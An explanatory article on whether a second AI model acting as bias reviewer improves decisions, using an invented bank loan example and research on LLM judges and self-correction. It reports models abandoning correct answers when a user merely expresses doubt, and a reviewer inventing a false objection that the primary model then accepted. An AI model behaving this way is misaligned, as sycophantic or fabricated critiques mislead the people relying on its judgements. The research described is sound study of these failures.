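# Why adding a second AI model as bias reviewer often fails to change outcomes

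## What does it mean for one model to review another for bias?

In bias review by a second model, one large language model (a program trained on text that responds to written instructions) makes a decision and another model checks it for bias. Developers add this check when software makes more decisions about people, or grades more answers, than staff could read. Experiments on whether the check improves decisions have had mixed results.

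Suppose a bank receives 200 loan applications from small businesses each week. One model, called the primary model, reads the files and ranks them from strongest to weakest, and loan officers work down the list until the week's money runs out. The bank suspects that the ranking favours some owners for reasons unrelated to repayment, so it asks a second model, called the reviewer, to check the list for bias. The bank could also use the primary model as the reviewer by sending the list back to it with a new instruction.

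Banks have tried both parts of this invented example. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the territory's banking regulator, describes them in *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025). One bank in its trial programme trained a model to judge whether a small business qualifies for a loan and to write out its steps, for instance that a debt coverage ratio of 1.4 exceeds the policy threshold of 1.2. The HKMA also provides a sample instruction for a second model, which scores a chatbot's reply from 1 to 5 on fairness, stereotyping and inclusivity and gives a short reason for each score. The instruction is meant for testing chatbots, not for checking live loan decisions, though adapting it for that purpose would take little change.

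### Two kinds of bias

In the experiments, a decision is biased when something that should not affect it does. This definition covers two rather different problems.

One kind of bias is unequal treatment of people who differ only in a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic such as race, sex or religion that the decision-maker should not use. If two firms have the same revenue, debts and repayment record, and one ranks lower because of its owner's ethnicity, the ranking is biased in this sense. Even when the file doesn't state the attribute, a name or address can suggest it. Information that stands in for a protected attribute is called a proxy. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) leaves race out of its mortgage applications and varies only the neighbourhood.

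The other problem is judgement swayed by an irrelevant cue. Most research on this concerns LLM judges, models that grade answers or pick the better of two. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) gave early definitions of two such biases, one towards answers in a certain position and one towards long answers. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) expanded the list to twelve, and *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) adds deference to the view of the person asking. Five of these cues recur in the research, and each has a plausible counterpart at the bank.

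| Bias | What sways the judgement | How it could enter the loan ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position | Place in the list | The first file in the batch ranks higher than it would further down |
| Verbosity | Length | A padded business plan outranks a short one with the same figures |
| Authority | A claimed expert or a citation | A quotation from a famous economist lifts a weak application |
| Bandwagon | A claimed majority | The applicant writes that most banks would approve the loan |
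| Sycophancy | The user's stated view | The loan officer mentions a favourite before asking for the ranking |

The catalogue of judge biases goes out of date quickly. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) found that the LLM judges of 2026 hardly react to answer order and now mark padded answers down, so "verbosity bias" is best read as a reaction to length in either direction. In a bias review, such cues can sway both the primary model and the reviewer, which is itself an LLM judge.

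### How to measure it

Every method uses the same comparison, which Ye and colleagues formalize. A judge gives verdict *y* on a prompt *P*. The researcher changes one thing in *P* that should not affect the verdict, producing *P̂*, and records the new verdict *ŷ*. If *y* and *ŷ* differ, the judge is biased with respect to that change.

For unequal treatment, the change produces pairs of cases that are identical except for one attribute. American housing enforcers used this method long before language models existed. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) recounts how testers with similar means but a different race, gender or disability looked for homes, and enforcers compared what agents recommended to them. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan applied the method to job applications, using résumés that differed in the apparent race of the name. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026)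 follows that study directly, using 1,500 pairs of mortgage prompts. Both prompts in a pair have the same credit score, income and loan, but one has a typically Black name and the other a typically White name.

Agarwal and colleagues start from real American mortgage applications. The model receives each one twice, once with its actual neighbourhood, where minority residents are numerous, and once with a majority-White neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. Each of the 8,373 pairs has four possible outcomes: the model denies both versions, approves both, denies only the minority-neighbourhood version (*b* pairs) or denies only the White-neighbourhood version (*c* pairs). The gap in denial rates is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, where *n* is the total number of pairs. If *n* is 1,000, *b* is 90 and *c* is 40, the gap is 5 percentage points. McNemar's test, the usual test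 for paired yes-or-no outcomes, gives the probability that a split at least as lopsided as 90 to 40 would arise by chance. The study also compares the reasons for denial, since two applicants who are both denied may have different problems to fix before they reapply.

Arslan (2026), in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, counts differently, pairing hospital patients of equal clinical severity and treating every pair with unequal outcomes as biased, whichever patient fared worse. On the invented figures above, that count would be 13%, not 5%. It includes unfairness that runs in both directions and cancels out in the gap, but it also includes inconsistency, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt.

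Testing rankings for bias takes more care than testing yes-or-no decisions. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) place four candidates side by side under names that signal different races. When the four files are otherwise identical, models nearly always recognise a fairness test and declare a tie, so the result doesn't show how they treat ordinary applicants. The study therefore also mixes files of different quality and rotates the names through them, so that no single request looks like an audit. A bank testing its loan ranking would need to disguise the test in a similar way.

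To test for position bias, a researcher shows the judge the same two answers in both orders. A judge that picks the first slot both times has preferred each answer once. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) calls the share of pairs on which this happens the swap-flip rate. If ties are allowed, the judge may also declare a tie in one order and pick a winner in the other, which the study counts separately from a full reversal.

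To test the remaining cues, researchers have to insert them. Wang and colleagues take multiple-choice questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology and add a sentence favouring one option, such as a claim that most respondents chose B. The question and its right answer stay the same, so any loss of accuracy comes from the added sentence. Lukassen and colleagues point out that the cue's placement matters. If a judge favours answers with citations, a fake citation causes errors only when it is attached to the worse answer. If the judge marks down answers with citations, a fake one on the worse answer makes the judge look more accurate than it is, and the bias causes errors only when the citation is moved to the better answer.

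The study also corrects for verdicts that change by chance. It sends each original prompt twice and subtracts the share of verdicts that change on repetition from the share that change with the cue. If 12% of verdicts change with the cue and 4% change without it, only the excess of 8 percentage points counts as bias.

An experiment can show that a reviewer restored the right answer to a multiple-choice question, but a loan ranking has no right answer to restore. If one twin ranks 30th and the other 60th, they were treated unequally, but the comparison doesn't show which rank was fair, and a reviewer could equalise them by moving either twin.

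### Choices in setting up a review

Before the bank switches the reviewer on, it must make several decisions, starting with which model to use. It can use the primary model itself (self-review), a larger or smaller model from the same family, or a model from a different developer's family (cross-family review). *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of work on self-correction, draws a similar distinction between same-model and cross-model correction.

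Reviewers also differ in how much power they have over the final decision. In advisory review, the reviewer's comments go back to the primary model, which may revise the ranking or ignore the comments. Kamoi and colleagues describe the usual sequence as a first response, feedback and refinement. In deciding review, the reviewer issues the final answer. Microsoft's Researcher, a research assistant within Copilot, comes close to this. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on the company's blog, describes a reviewer that checks a draft's sources, completeness and evidence and then produces the improved report. According to Microsoft's help page, OpenAI's GPT writes the draft and Anthropic's Claude makes the second pass, so the reviewer is also cross-family. A reviewer can also have no part in the decision. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026)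 proposes a read-only auditor for automated trading that sorts through past decisions and drafts findings but cannot alter the trading system or its records.

The bank must also decide whether to give the reviewer only the ranking or also the primary model's written reasoning. Wang and colleagues pass on everything because they think a reasoning trace may show where a cue overrode the evidence. They don't warn the reviewer that bias may be present, because a warning could make it overcorrect. HKMA's sample instruction, by contrast, lists the faults to look for. In the loan case, though, written reasoning may not reveal the bias, since a model that marked a firm down for its owner's address may well write only about revenue and debt.

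Last, the reviewer may or may not bring new information. When a model revises its own answer without new information, researchers call it intrinsic self-correction. External feedback is information that the primary model did not have when it answered, such as a test result, a database fact or the right answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) gives the results of running code, search engines and calculators as examples. Kamoi and colleagues also count comments from a stronger model. Under the narrower definition used here, a second opinion on the same file is not external feedback, because it is based on the same evidence. Kamoi and colleagues also warn that experiments which supply the right answer are unrealistic, since a deployed system does not have it.

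Of the four choices, the one about information probably matters most for unequal treatment. Detecting unequal treatment requires comparing two decisions, and a reviewer given one ranking has only one of them. It can guess that application 57 would have ranked higher under another owner's name, but someone would have to change the name and rerun the primary model to find out, and the result would be external feedback.

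### Why people expect a second model to help

A university, a regulator and a bank have each proposed using one AI system to check another. *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* (2025), a University of Zurich news article about the university's own research on how models rate texts, suggests asking the same question with and without the author's identity, or checking the results "with a second LLM". The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) promotes "AI vs AI" strategies, in which one system runs automated quality checks on another's output. Hang Seng Bank plans to test an "AI reviewer" that examines its chatbot's answers before customers receive them, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal in *恒生兩個用例入選金管局GenA.I.沙盒++* (2026).

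Using a model as the reviewer is appealing partly because it can check more decisions than people can. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* starts from the fact that trading agents act continuously and human reviewers cannot read every decision. The idea also resembles the practice in human institutions, where the person who prepares the accounts does not audit them. Arslan notes that developers split decisions into stages with a dedicated audit step because they assume specialisation and independent oversight make the whole more reliable.

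One hypothesis, which Kamoi and colleagues trace through the self-correction literature, is that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. This clearly applies to checking a sum in a loan file, but less obviously to spotting a proxy for ethnicity in an otherwise reasonable ranking. Wang and colleagues draw on the "bias blind spot" from social psychology, people's tendency to notice bias in others more readily than in themselves, and infer that a model is likely to audit its own reasoning poorly. They expect a reviewer from a different model family to do better because different training data and methods should give it different blind spots. The trading survey also recommends a different model family for this reason, and adds that the auditor should base its conclusions on records, since otherwise they are one more unverified claim.

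The argument from different blind spots holds only if the models' blind spots actually differ, and the Zurich article gives reason to doubt that they do. All four models in that research, each from a different developer and including China's DeepSeek, agreed less with a text when falsely told that its author was Chinese. If a user had checked one of them against another, the second would have tended to confirm the first one's bias.

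### Flags and decisions

A reviewer can succeed by raising a flag, which is a statement that a decision looks biased, or by getting the final decision changed. These two kinds of success are easy to confuse. Arslan's study separately counts how often twin patients end up with different outcomes and how often, when they do, the record contains a flag.

At the bank, the reviewer can flag bias without changing any outcome. Suppose it flags twelve applications as ranked unfairly low, and the primary model receives the comments but returns the same ranking. A dashboard would show twelve catches, but the twelve applicants' positions would not change. In Wang and colleagues' set-up, the reviewer can change the outcome without flagging anything, because it is not instructed to label bias and its answer replaces the primary model's.

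Flags are useful when a person acts on them. A loan officer could reread the twelve files, and a compliance team could use the pattern to retrain the primary model. But the number of flags does not show whether decisions became fairer. To find out, the bank has to run its paired cases through the whole system, including the reviewer, and compare the gap in the final rankings with the gap the primary model produces alone.

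## What has to happen for a review to change the result?

A review can turn a wrong answer into a right one (a repair) or a right answer into a wrong one (damage). Which happens more often depends on the reviewer and on how many answers were wrong before the review.

To count repairs and damage, a tester needs decisions with known right answers, and the bank's weekly ranking has none. Suppose the bank instead tests its reviewer on 200 old applications for which its credit staff have agreed whether to approve or decline. The primary model gets 160 right and 40 wrong. The reviewer then repairs 10 of the 40 wrong decisions and damages 16 of the 160 right ones, which leaves 154 right. The bank ends up with six fewer right decisions, even though the reviewer repaired a quarter of the wrong ones and damaged only a tenth of the right ones.

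### The break-even point

Let *p* be the failure rate, the share of the primary model's answers that are wrong before review. Let *r* be the recovery rate, the share of those wrong answers that end up right, and *d* the disruption rate, the share of right answers that end up wrong. Repairs then make up *p*·*r* of all answers and damage makes up (1 − *p*)·*d*, so review changes accuracy by

*p*·*r* − (1 − *p*)·*d*.

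This is positive when *p*·*r* is larger than (1 − *p*)·*d*. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*·(*r* + *d*) > *d*, so review helps only if

*p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*).

At the bank, *r* is 0.25 and *d* is 0.10, so the threshold is 0.10/0.35, or about 29%. The primary model is wrong only 20% of the time, so the review makes the results worse. The same reviewer would help a worse primary model. If 80 of the 200 decisions had been wrong, it would have repaired 20 of them and damaged 12 correct ones, a net gain of eight.

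Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, state the condition in this form and advise developers to estimate the three rates on 50 to 100 tasks before turning on a reviewer. That is a small sample when failures are rare. A primary model with 95% accuracy would make two or three errors in 50 tasks, which is far too few to estimate *r*.

The condition gets much harder to meet as the primary model improves. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) rewrites it as a multiplier. To break even, *r* must equal *d* times the number of right answers for every wrong one. That ratio is 3 when the primary model is 75% accurate and 19 when it is 95% accurate. The table applies the rule to a reviewer that damages only 2% of right answers.

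| Accuracy before review | Right answers for every wrong one | Recovery rate needed to break even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 | 2% |
| 75% | 3 | 6% |
| 90% | 9 | 18% |
| 95% | 19 | 38% |
| 99% | 99 | Impossible (198%) |

If the first model is 95% accurate, even a reviewer that corrected every error would lower overall accuracy if it also spoiled more than one in 19 right answers. The same arithmetic applies in other fields. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) describes a controller that makes a robot arm back up and retry when a small network predicts failure. On one set of tasks, the robot already succeeded 124 times for every failure, so turning 1% of the successes into failures would have outweighed rescuing every failure.

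Bias review probably belongs in the lower rows of the table. A bank is unlikely to deploy a model that treats half its applicants unfairly, so most of the decisions a bias reviewer reads need no change. Even a low rate of mistaken changes can then outweigh the corrections.

### Why the rates don't carry over

The formula is just arithmetic, so it holds for any set of answers once someone has counted the changes. A developer who uses it to predict results has to assume that *r* and *d* will stay the same on new tasks or with new models, but they often change.

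Reitich gave one model another model's worked solution to an arithmetic problem and asked it to solve the problem itself. This isn't quite review, but it can repair or damage answers in the same way. When Llama 3.2 received Mistral's solutions, it repaired 32 of its 81 wrong answers but damaged 114 of its 419 right ones, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. When Mistral received Llama's solutions to the same 500 problems, it repaired 263 of its 327 wrong answers and damaged only 10 of its 173 right ones, and its accuracy rose from 35% to 85%. Swapping the roles doubled the share of wrong answers repaired and cut the share of right answers damaged from 27% to 6%. Reitich concludes that these rates depend on the particular set-up, including its tasks and inputs, and are not fixed properties of a model.

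The recovery rate may also fall as the primary model gets better, which would make the table above too optimistic. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, asked three older models to recheck their own wrong answers to 500 school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-Chat had made only 30 errors and fixed 5 of them (17%), while GPT-3.5 had made 168 and fixed 45 (27%). Li attributes this to stronger models making fewer but deeper errors, such as misreading the problem, while weaker ones make arithmetic mistakes. With only 30 errors from the stronger model, the difference could easily be chance. Li did not test how many right answers a recheck would turn wrong, but losing just six of DeepSeek-Chat's 470 right answers would have outweighed its five fixes, while GPT-3.5 could have lost 45 of its 332 and still broken even.

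Repeating the review does not solve the problem. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) distinguished a model's ability to keep right answers from its ability to correct wrong ones, and *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) tracks both over repeated rounds of self-review. If a round spoils a fraction *d* of the right answers and repairs a fraction *r* of the wrong ones, accuracy goes from *a* to *a*·(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)·*r*. When *r* and *d* stay constant, repeated rounds bring accuracy to *r*/(*r* + *d*), the level at which repairs and damage cancel out. That level is 71% for the bank's reviewer, so each extra round would lower accuracy from the primary model's initial 80% toward 71%. The rates probably do not stay constant, though, because the errors that remain after a few rounds are the ones that review has already failed to fix.

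### From a flag to a repair

Several things have to go right before a wrong answer becomes a right one. In advisory review there are three. The reviewer has to flag the error, the primary model has to change its answer, and the new answer has to be correct. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Precise but Uncoupled*, call this chain detection, uptake and repair. As rates, it reads

*r* = recall × uptake × chance that the change is right.

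Recall is the share of wrong answers that the reviewer flags, and uptake is the share of flags after which the answer changes. The share of errors corrected is recall times uptake times the share of changes that are right, so one low rate keeps the total low even if the other two are high. A reviewer with 90% recall and 90% uptake still corrects only 8% of errors if one change in ten is right. If the primary model never acts on a flag, the review corrects no errors.

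In practice, a change often has a low chance of being right. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) found that between 53% and 94% of revised answers were wrong, depending on the model and the test. Most of these were miscorrections, in which one wrong answer replaces another. Miscorrections cannot happen in the bank's approve-or-decline test, where changing a wrong answer always gives the right one, but they can happen in many ways in a ranking of 200 firms.

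Damage has a matching chain:

*d* = false-rejection rate × uptake × chance that the change is wrong.

The false-rejection rate is the share of right answers that the reviewer flags as wrong. When a problem has only one right answer, any change to that answer is damage, so the last term is always 1. In that case, *d* depends only on the false-rejection rate and on how often the primary model changes a right answer after the reviewer flags it.

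The uptake can differ between the two formulas. A primary model that accepted objections to its wrong answers and rejected objections to its right ones would get most of the benefit of a review and little of the harm. In deciding review, the primary model cannot keep its answer when the reviewer disagrees.

### Three reviewers on the same 100 answers

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, measured every link in both chains on 100 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad mathematics. Tanveer kept only problems whose answer was a whole number or a decimal, so that a program could grade them without another model's judgement. The primary model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, solved each problem once and got 52 right.

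Three reviewers then read the same 100 solutions without seeing the correct answers. One was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite itself. The cross-family reviewer was gpt-oss-20b, a mid-sized open model from OpenAI, and the weak reviewer was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which can solve almost none of these problems. Each reviewer accepted or rejected every solution and wrote a critique of each one it rejected. The primary model then received the rejected solution with the critique and revised once. The review was advisory, so the model could return the same answer.

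| | Self-review | Cross-family reviewer | Weak reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rejections | 59 | 28 | 2 |
| Wrong answers rejected (recall) | 41 of 48 (85%) | 27 of 48 (56%) | 2 of 48 (4%) |
| Right answers rejected (false-rejection rate) | 18 of 52 (35%) | 1 of 52 (2%) | 0 of 52 |
| Rejected wrong answers that changed | 32 of 41 | 24 of 27 | 0 of 2 |
| Repairs | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Miscorrections | 23 | 12 | 0 |
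| Damage | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Right answers after review | 58 | 64 | 52 |

The cross-family reviewer's gain of 12 is solid for an experiment of this size. It improved 12 answers and worsened none, and by McNemar's test, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 0.05% of the time. Self-review gained six, improving nine answers and worsening three, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time.

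The weak reviewer accepted nearly every solution. It praised one for correctly reaching the answer 6, when the right answer was 133. Both of its rejections were justified, but the primary model returned the same wrong answers. The review changed no results and roughly doubled the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process and developers pay for).

### Why the highest recall did not bring the largest gain

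Self-review caught 41 of the 48 errors, 14 more than the cross-family reviewer, but ended with six fewer correct answers. Half of that gap came from repairing fewer errors. The recovery rate is the share of errors caught, times the share of those catches that led to a changed answer, times the share of changed answers that were right. It was 0.85 × 0.78 × 0.28 = 0.19 for self-review and 0.56 × 0.89 × 0.50 = 0.25 for the cross-family reviewer. Self-review lost its lead at the last step, where only 9 of its 32 changed answers were right.

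It's unclear how much that step shows. The critiques may have been worse, or the extra errors that self-review caught may have been harder to fix. Tanveer compares repairs as a share of all changed answers, 9 of 35 after self-review and 12 of 24 after cross-family review, and the difference is not significant. The remaining changes ended in a wrong answer. They made up 74% of changes after self-review, well inside the range that Nilayam and colleagues found, and 50% after cross-family review.

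The other half of the gap is damage, meaning right answers that the reviewer rejects, and the evidence for it is much stronger. Self-review rejected 18 of the 52 right answers. The cross-family reviewer rejected one, which self-review had also rejected. That leaves 17 right answers that only self-review rejected and none that only the cross-family reviewer rejected, a split that chance would produce about once in 65,000 trials. A reviewer can easily get high recall by rejecting a lot, and self-review rejected more than half of all the answers it reviewed.

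Some of the reviewer's objections were made up. In one geometry problem, it rejected a correct count of 17 circles because some of them supposedly had to coincide, and the primary model accepted the objection and changed its answer to 7.

Only three of the 18 false rejections did any harm, because the primary model returned its original answer after the other 15. The disruption rate was therefore 3 in 52, or 6%, which puts the break-even failure rate at 24%. The primary model's failure rate was 48%, so self-review produced a net gain. If the primary model had acted on all 18, the disruption rate would have been 35%, the break-even point 65%, and the final score 52 + 9 − 18 = 43. Tanveer says only that accuracy would have dropped below 52. The figure of 43 is slightly too low, since a primary model that deferred more to the reviewer would also have acted on the nine justified rejections it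 ignored. At the success rate of 9 in 32, those would have added two or three repairs, for a total of 45 or 46.

Tanveer attributes the 15 survivals to "revision inertia". That term seems wrong, because an inert model would have kept its answer about equally often after justified and false rejections, but this one changed its answer after 78% of the justified rejections and 17% of the false ones. More likely, it reworked each problem and got the same number where it could solve the problem reliably. If so, some of the repairs may also be due more to the second attempt than to the critique. The models ran with some randomness, so a new attempt could give a different answer, and the experiment has no condition in which the primary model tried again without a critique.

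On either explanation, the primary model prevented the damage, not the reviewer. A developer who looked only at the three damaged answers might conclude that self-review was safe and give it the final say. Nothing would then stop a false rejection from changing the result. Tanveer concludes that developers should choose reviewers for precision, the share of their rejections that are justified, before recall. Precision was 69% for self-review (41 of 59 rejections) and 96% for the cross-family reviewer (27 of 28).

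### How far the experiment can be trusted

Tanveer fairly calls the work a controlled pilot, since it covers one primary model, one prompt for the reviewers, one round of revision and 100 problems from a single difficulty band. The two stronger reviewers did not differ significantly in final accuracy, at 64 and 58 (a gap that size has a 24% probability of arising by chance). The firm findings are that the cross-family reviewer did better than no review and that self-review raised far more false alarms.

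The reviewers also received only the last 2,000 characters of each solution. Tanveer shortened the input for all three because, in a first run, the provider's rate limit cut off the cross-family reviewer's output on 29% of problems. A reviewer that doesn't receive the opening steps may flag a gap that isn't there, which could have inflated self-review's false rejections. The change also affected the weak reviewer, which had returned mostly empty text with the longer prompt, so the set-up may partly explain why it was useless.

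Even after the change, 16% of the cross-family reviewer's reviews were unusable, and Tanveer counted them as acceptances. Tanveer notes that the reviewer's actual recall may therefore be higher than 56%. Its actual false-rejection rate may also be higher than 2%, because some of the unusable reviews might have rejected right answers.

The experiment's design doesn't fully support the title's claim about capability. It has only one reviewer at each capability level, and the reviewers also differ in developer and training. The cross-family reviewer may have done better because it was more capable, because it came from a different family, or because of something specific to gpt-oss-20b.

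### Comparing the review with the reviewer alone

Tanveer also doesn't report how many of the 100 problems gpt-oss-20b solves by itself. If it solves 70, a developer would do better to use gpt-oss-20b as the primary model, without a review. The net-change formula doesn't account for this because it compares the reviewed answers only with the primary model's original answers.

Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, add the missing comparison with the stronger model working alone. They took 48 pairs of open models and had each model review the other's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge, coding and reasoning. The reviewer wrote the final answer, so this was deciding review. Qwen3-8B's review raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in mathematics by 33 points, but Qwen3-8B working alone was 6 points more accurate than the reviewed answers. The reviewed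 answers were more accurate than the stronger model's own in only nine of the 96 combinations of model and reviewer.

In eight of those nine, the reviewer was the weaker model. This makes sense because a stronger reviewer has to produce a better result than it could alone, while a weaker reviewer only has to fix a few of the stronger model's errors and leave its other work unchanged. Weaker reviewers often fail at this too. Zhang and Shrestha looked at 26 combinations in which the reviewer was weaker by less than 8 points. Review produced significantly better results than the stronger model alone in seven of them and significantly worse results in another seven.

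The two groups of seven differed in how often the review turned a right answer into a wrong one, but hardly in how often it corrected a wrong one. On questions that only the primary model could solve alone, the final answer was still right 92% of the time in the successful group and 72% in the harmful one. On questions that only the reviewer could solve alone, the final answer was right 23% of the time in the successful group and 25% in the harmful one. The models tested were small to mid-sized and almost always ran without extended reasoning, so the percentages may not hold for the strongest current systems.

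## Can a model correct itself without outside information?

Self-review is the easiest kind of review to set up, because the developer only has to ask the same model to check its answer. In early 2023, several research groups reported large gains from self-review. By the end of that year, other researchers had traced much of the gain to help that a deployed model would not have. They had also found that intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answer without outside information, often made answers worse. Newer models do better, mainly on tasks where an answer is easy to check.

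### Where the early gains came from

Two early methods, RCI and Reflexion, had a model answer a question, criticise its own answer and try again. RCI's reported gains were about 7 percentage points on school mathematics and 15 on common-sense questions. In October 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, that both methods checked each attempt against the correct answer and had the model try again only if it was wrong.

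This helped the model a lot, even though it never saw the right answer. Only wrong answers went back for review, so the disruption rate was zero and every repair raised accuracy. A request for another attempt also meant that the last answer was wrong, which rules out an option on a multiple-choice test. On CommonSenseQA, a five-option test, GPT-3.5 got 75.8% of the questions right at first and 89.7% after repeated attempts. If it had instead guessed twice more among the options it had not yet tried, it would have reached about 88%.

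Huang and colleagues then repeated the procedure without using the correct answers. The model answered, looked for problems in its answer and answered again, deciding for itself whether to keep the original. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | First answer | After one self-review | After two | With the right answer as stop signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
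| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| Llama-2, school mathematics | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | Not tested |

GPT-4 and Llama-2 answered only 200 questions per test, so GPT-4's 2.5-point loss on common sense amounts to five questions and could be chance. The drops for GPT-3.5 on common sense and Llama-2 on mathematics are too large to be chance. Rewording the review request did not raise scores either, although with the mildest wording GPT-4-Turbo got only one fewer mathematics question right out of 200 after the first round.

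GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the mathematics problems. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than corrected a mistake. On the common-sense test, the wrong options tend to look relevant, so asking a model to find problems can easily lead it to switch from the right option to a plausible wrong one. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

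A third early method, Self-Refine, had a different flaw. One of its tasks was to write a text using 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt did not make clear that the model had to use all of them, but the review prompt asked for the missing ones. In the original experiment, self-review raised the share of words used from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement into the first prompt, GPT-3.5 used 82% of the words on the first try, and self-review lowered that to 75%.

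Self-review also takes extra calls to the model, which a developer could instead use to ask the question several times and take the most common answer. Huang and colleagues compared this kind of voting with debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read each other's answers and revise their own. A single answer was right on 76.7% of the school mathematics problems. Two rounds of debate, which take nine answers, reached 83.0%, while a vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%. A vote among three reached 82.5%, so most of debate's gain over a single answer probably came from having several answers, and very little from the criticism.

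### Finding an error and fixing it

If models struggle to correct themselves because they judge answers poorly, a model that is told where its error is should do better. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested finding errors and correcting them separately. The study collected 2,186 worked solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically and keeping track of objects that people swap. For four of the five kinds, at least three people marked the first wrong step in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly. The errors are easy to see. For example, one solution drops a word from a list of four halfway through the sorting.

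Five models then had to identify the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best and was right 53% of the time. When a model reasoned about each step separately, it wrongly flagged errors in many more of the error-free solutions, probably because each extra check is another chance of a false alarm.

To test whether PaLM 2 could fix errors, the researchers told it where the error was. The model rewrote the faulty step, with some randomness to produce a different version, and finished the solution from there. This repaired between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle. Restarting from a random step repaired between 5% and 22%, so knowing the location accounts for much of the benefit. "Can correct them" is a generous summary, since more than half of the wrong answers on every puzzle stayed wrong. The location also counts as external feedback, because it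 came from the annotators.

Some solutions reach the right answer despite containing an error, and rewriting the faulty step made up to 11% of correct answers wrong. In the puzzle with the swapped objects, the procedure fixed 44% of wrong answers and spoiled 7% of right ones. Tyen and colleagues calculate that these rates would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6%, but lower it from 99% to 92.8%. The 7% comes from only three of 45 solutions, so the 92.8% figure is rough.

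They also trained a smaller version of PaLM 2 to find errors, training it on four puzzles at a time and testing it on the fifth. It beat the larger version, which lacked this training, on four of the five puzzles. But it was right only 6% to 38% of the time, and their simulations suggest that backtracking needs an accuracy of about 60% to 70% to help.

### Answers that change when someone doubts them

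In advisory review, the primary model receives an objection and has to decide whether it is sound. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) tested how models respond to objections that gave no reasons. A model answered a classification question, a simulated user replied with a phrase such as "Are you sure?", and the model confirmed or changed its answer. Across 67,640 of these conversations, with ten models and seven tasks, the models changed 46% of their answers on average. All ten became less accurate, with an average loss of 17 percentage points.

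The drop depended heavily on the wording. It was 7 points after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and 23 points after "I don't think so, are you sure?", about the same as after a claim that the user's teacher had called the answer wrong. None of these phrases contains evidence about the question. A critique in a review pipeline usually contains some, but it also expresses disagreement, and this experiment suggests that disagreement alone can do considerable harm.

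All the models changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones, so they had some ability to detect their errors. Accuracy still fell because they had more right answers to lose. GPT-4, for example, started at 88% accuracy, then changed 10% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. For every 100 questions, it lost about nine right answers and could have corrected three or four wrong ones at most.

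Laban and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, on artificial conversations to teach it to keep right answers and give up wrong ones when challenged. The best version reduced the average drop in accuracy after a challenge from 9.5 points to 3.8, but accuracy still fell 13 points on unfamiliar tasks with the harshest challenges. They also note that a model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score on their measure, although a developer would want a model under review to correct its mistakes.

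### Stereotyped and toxic output

Self-correction has a better record with offensive output than with reasoning. In February 2023, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues reported in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* that models trained on human feedback could avoid harmful or stereotyped output when instructed to. The ability appeared at 22 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and usually grew with model size and with more training on human feedback. Huang and colleagues accept this result and suggest that self-correction works better here because a model can often recognise an inappropriate sentence even if it can't recognise a faulty argument.

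In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) found large gains even in Mistral-7B. They used questions from BBQ, a dataset about social stereotypes, and kept only those whose text does not contain the answer. The right response is therefore always that nobody can tell, and choosing a person from either group counts as biased. On questions about age, Mistral gave the unbiased response 59% of the time at first, 87% after repeated instructions to avoid stereotypes, and 99% when it also wrote out its reasoning.

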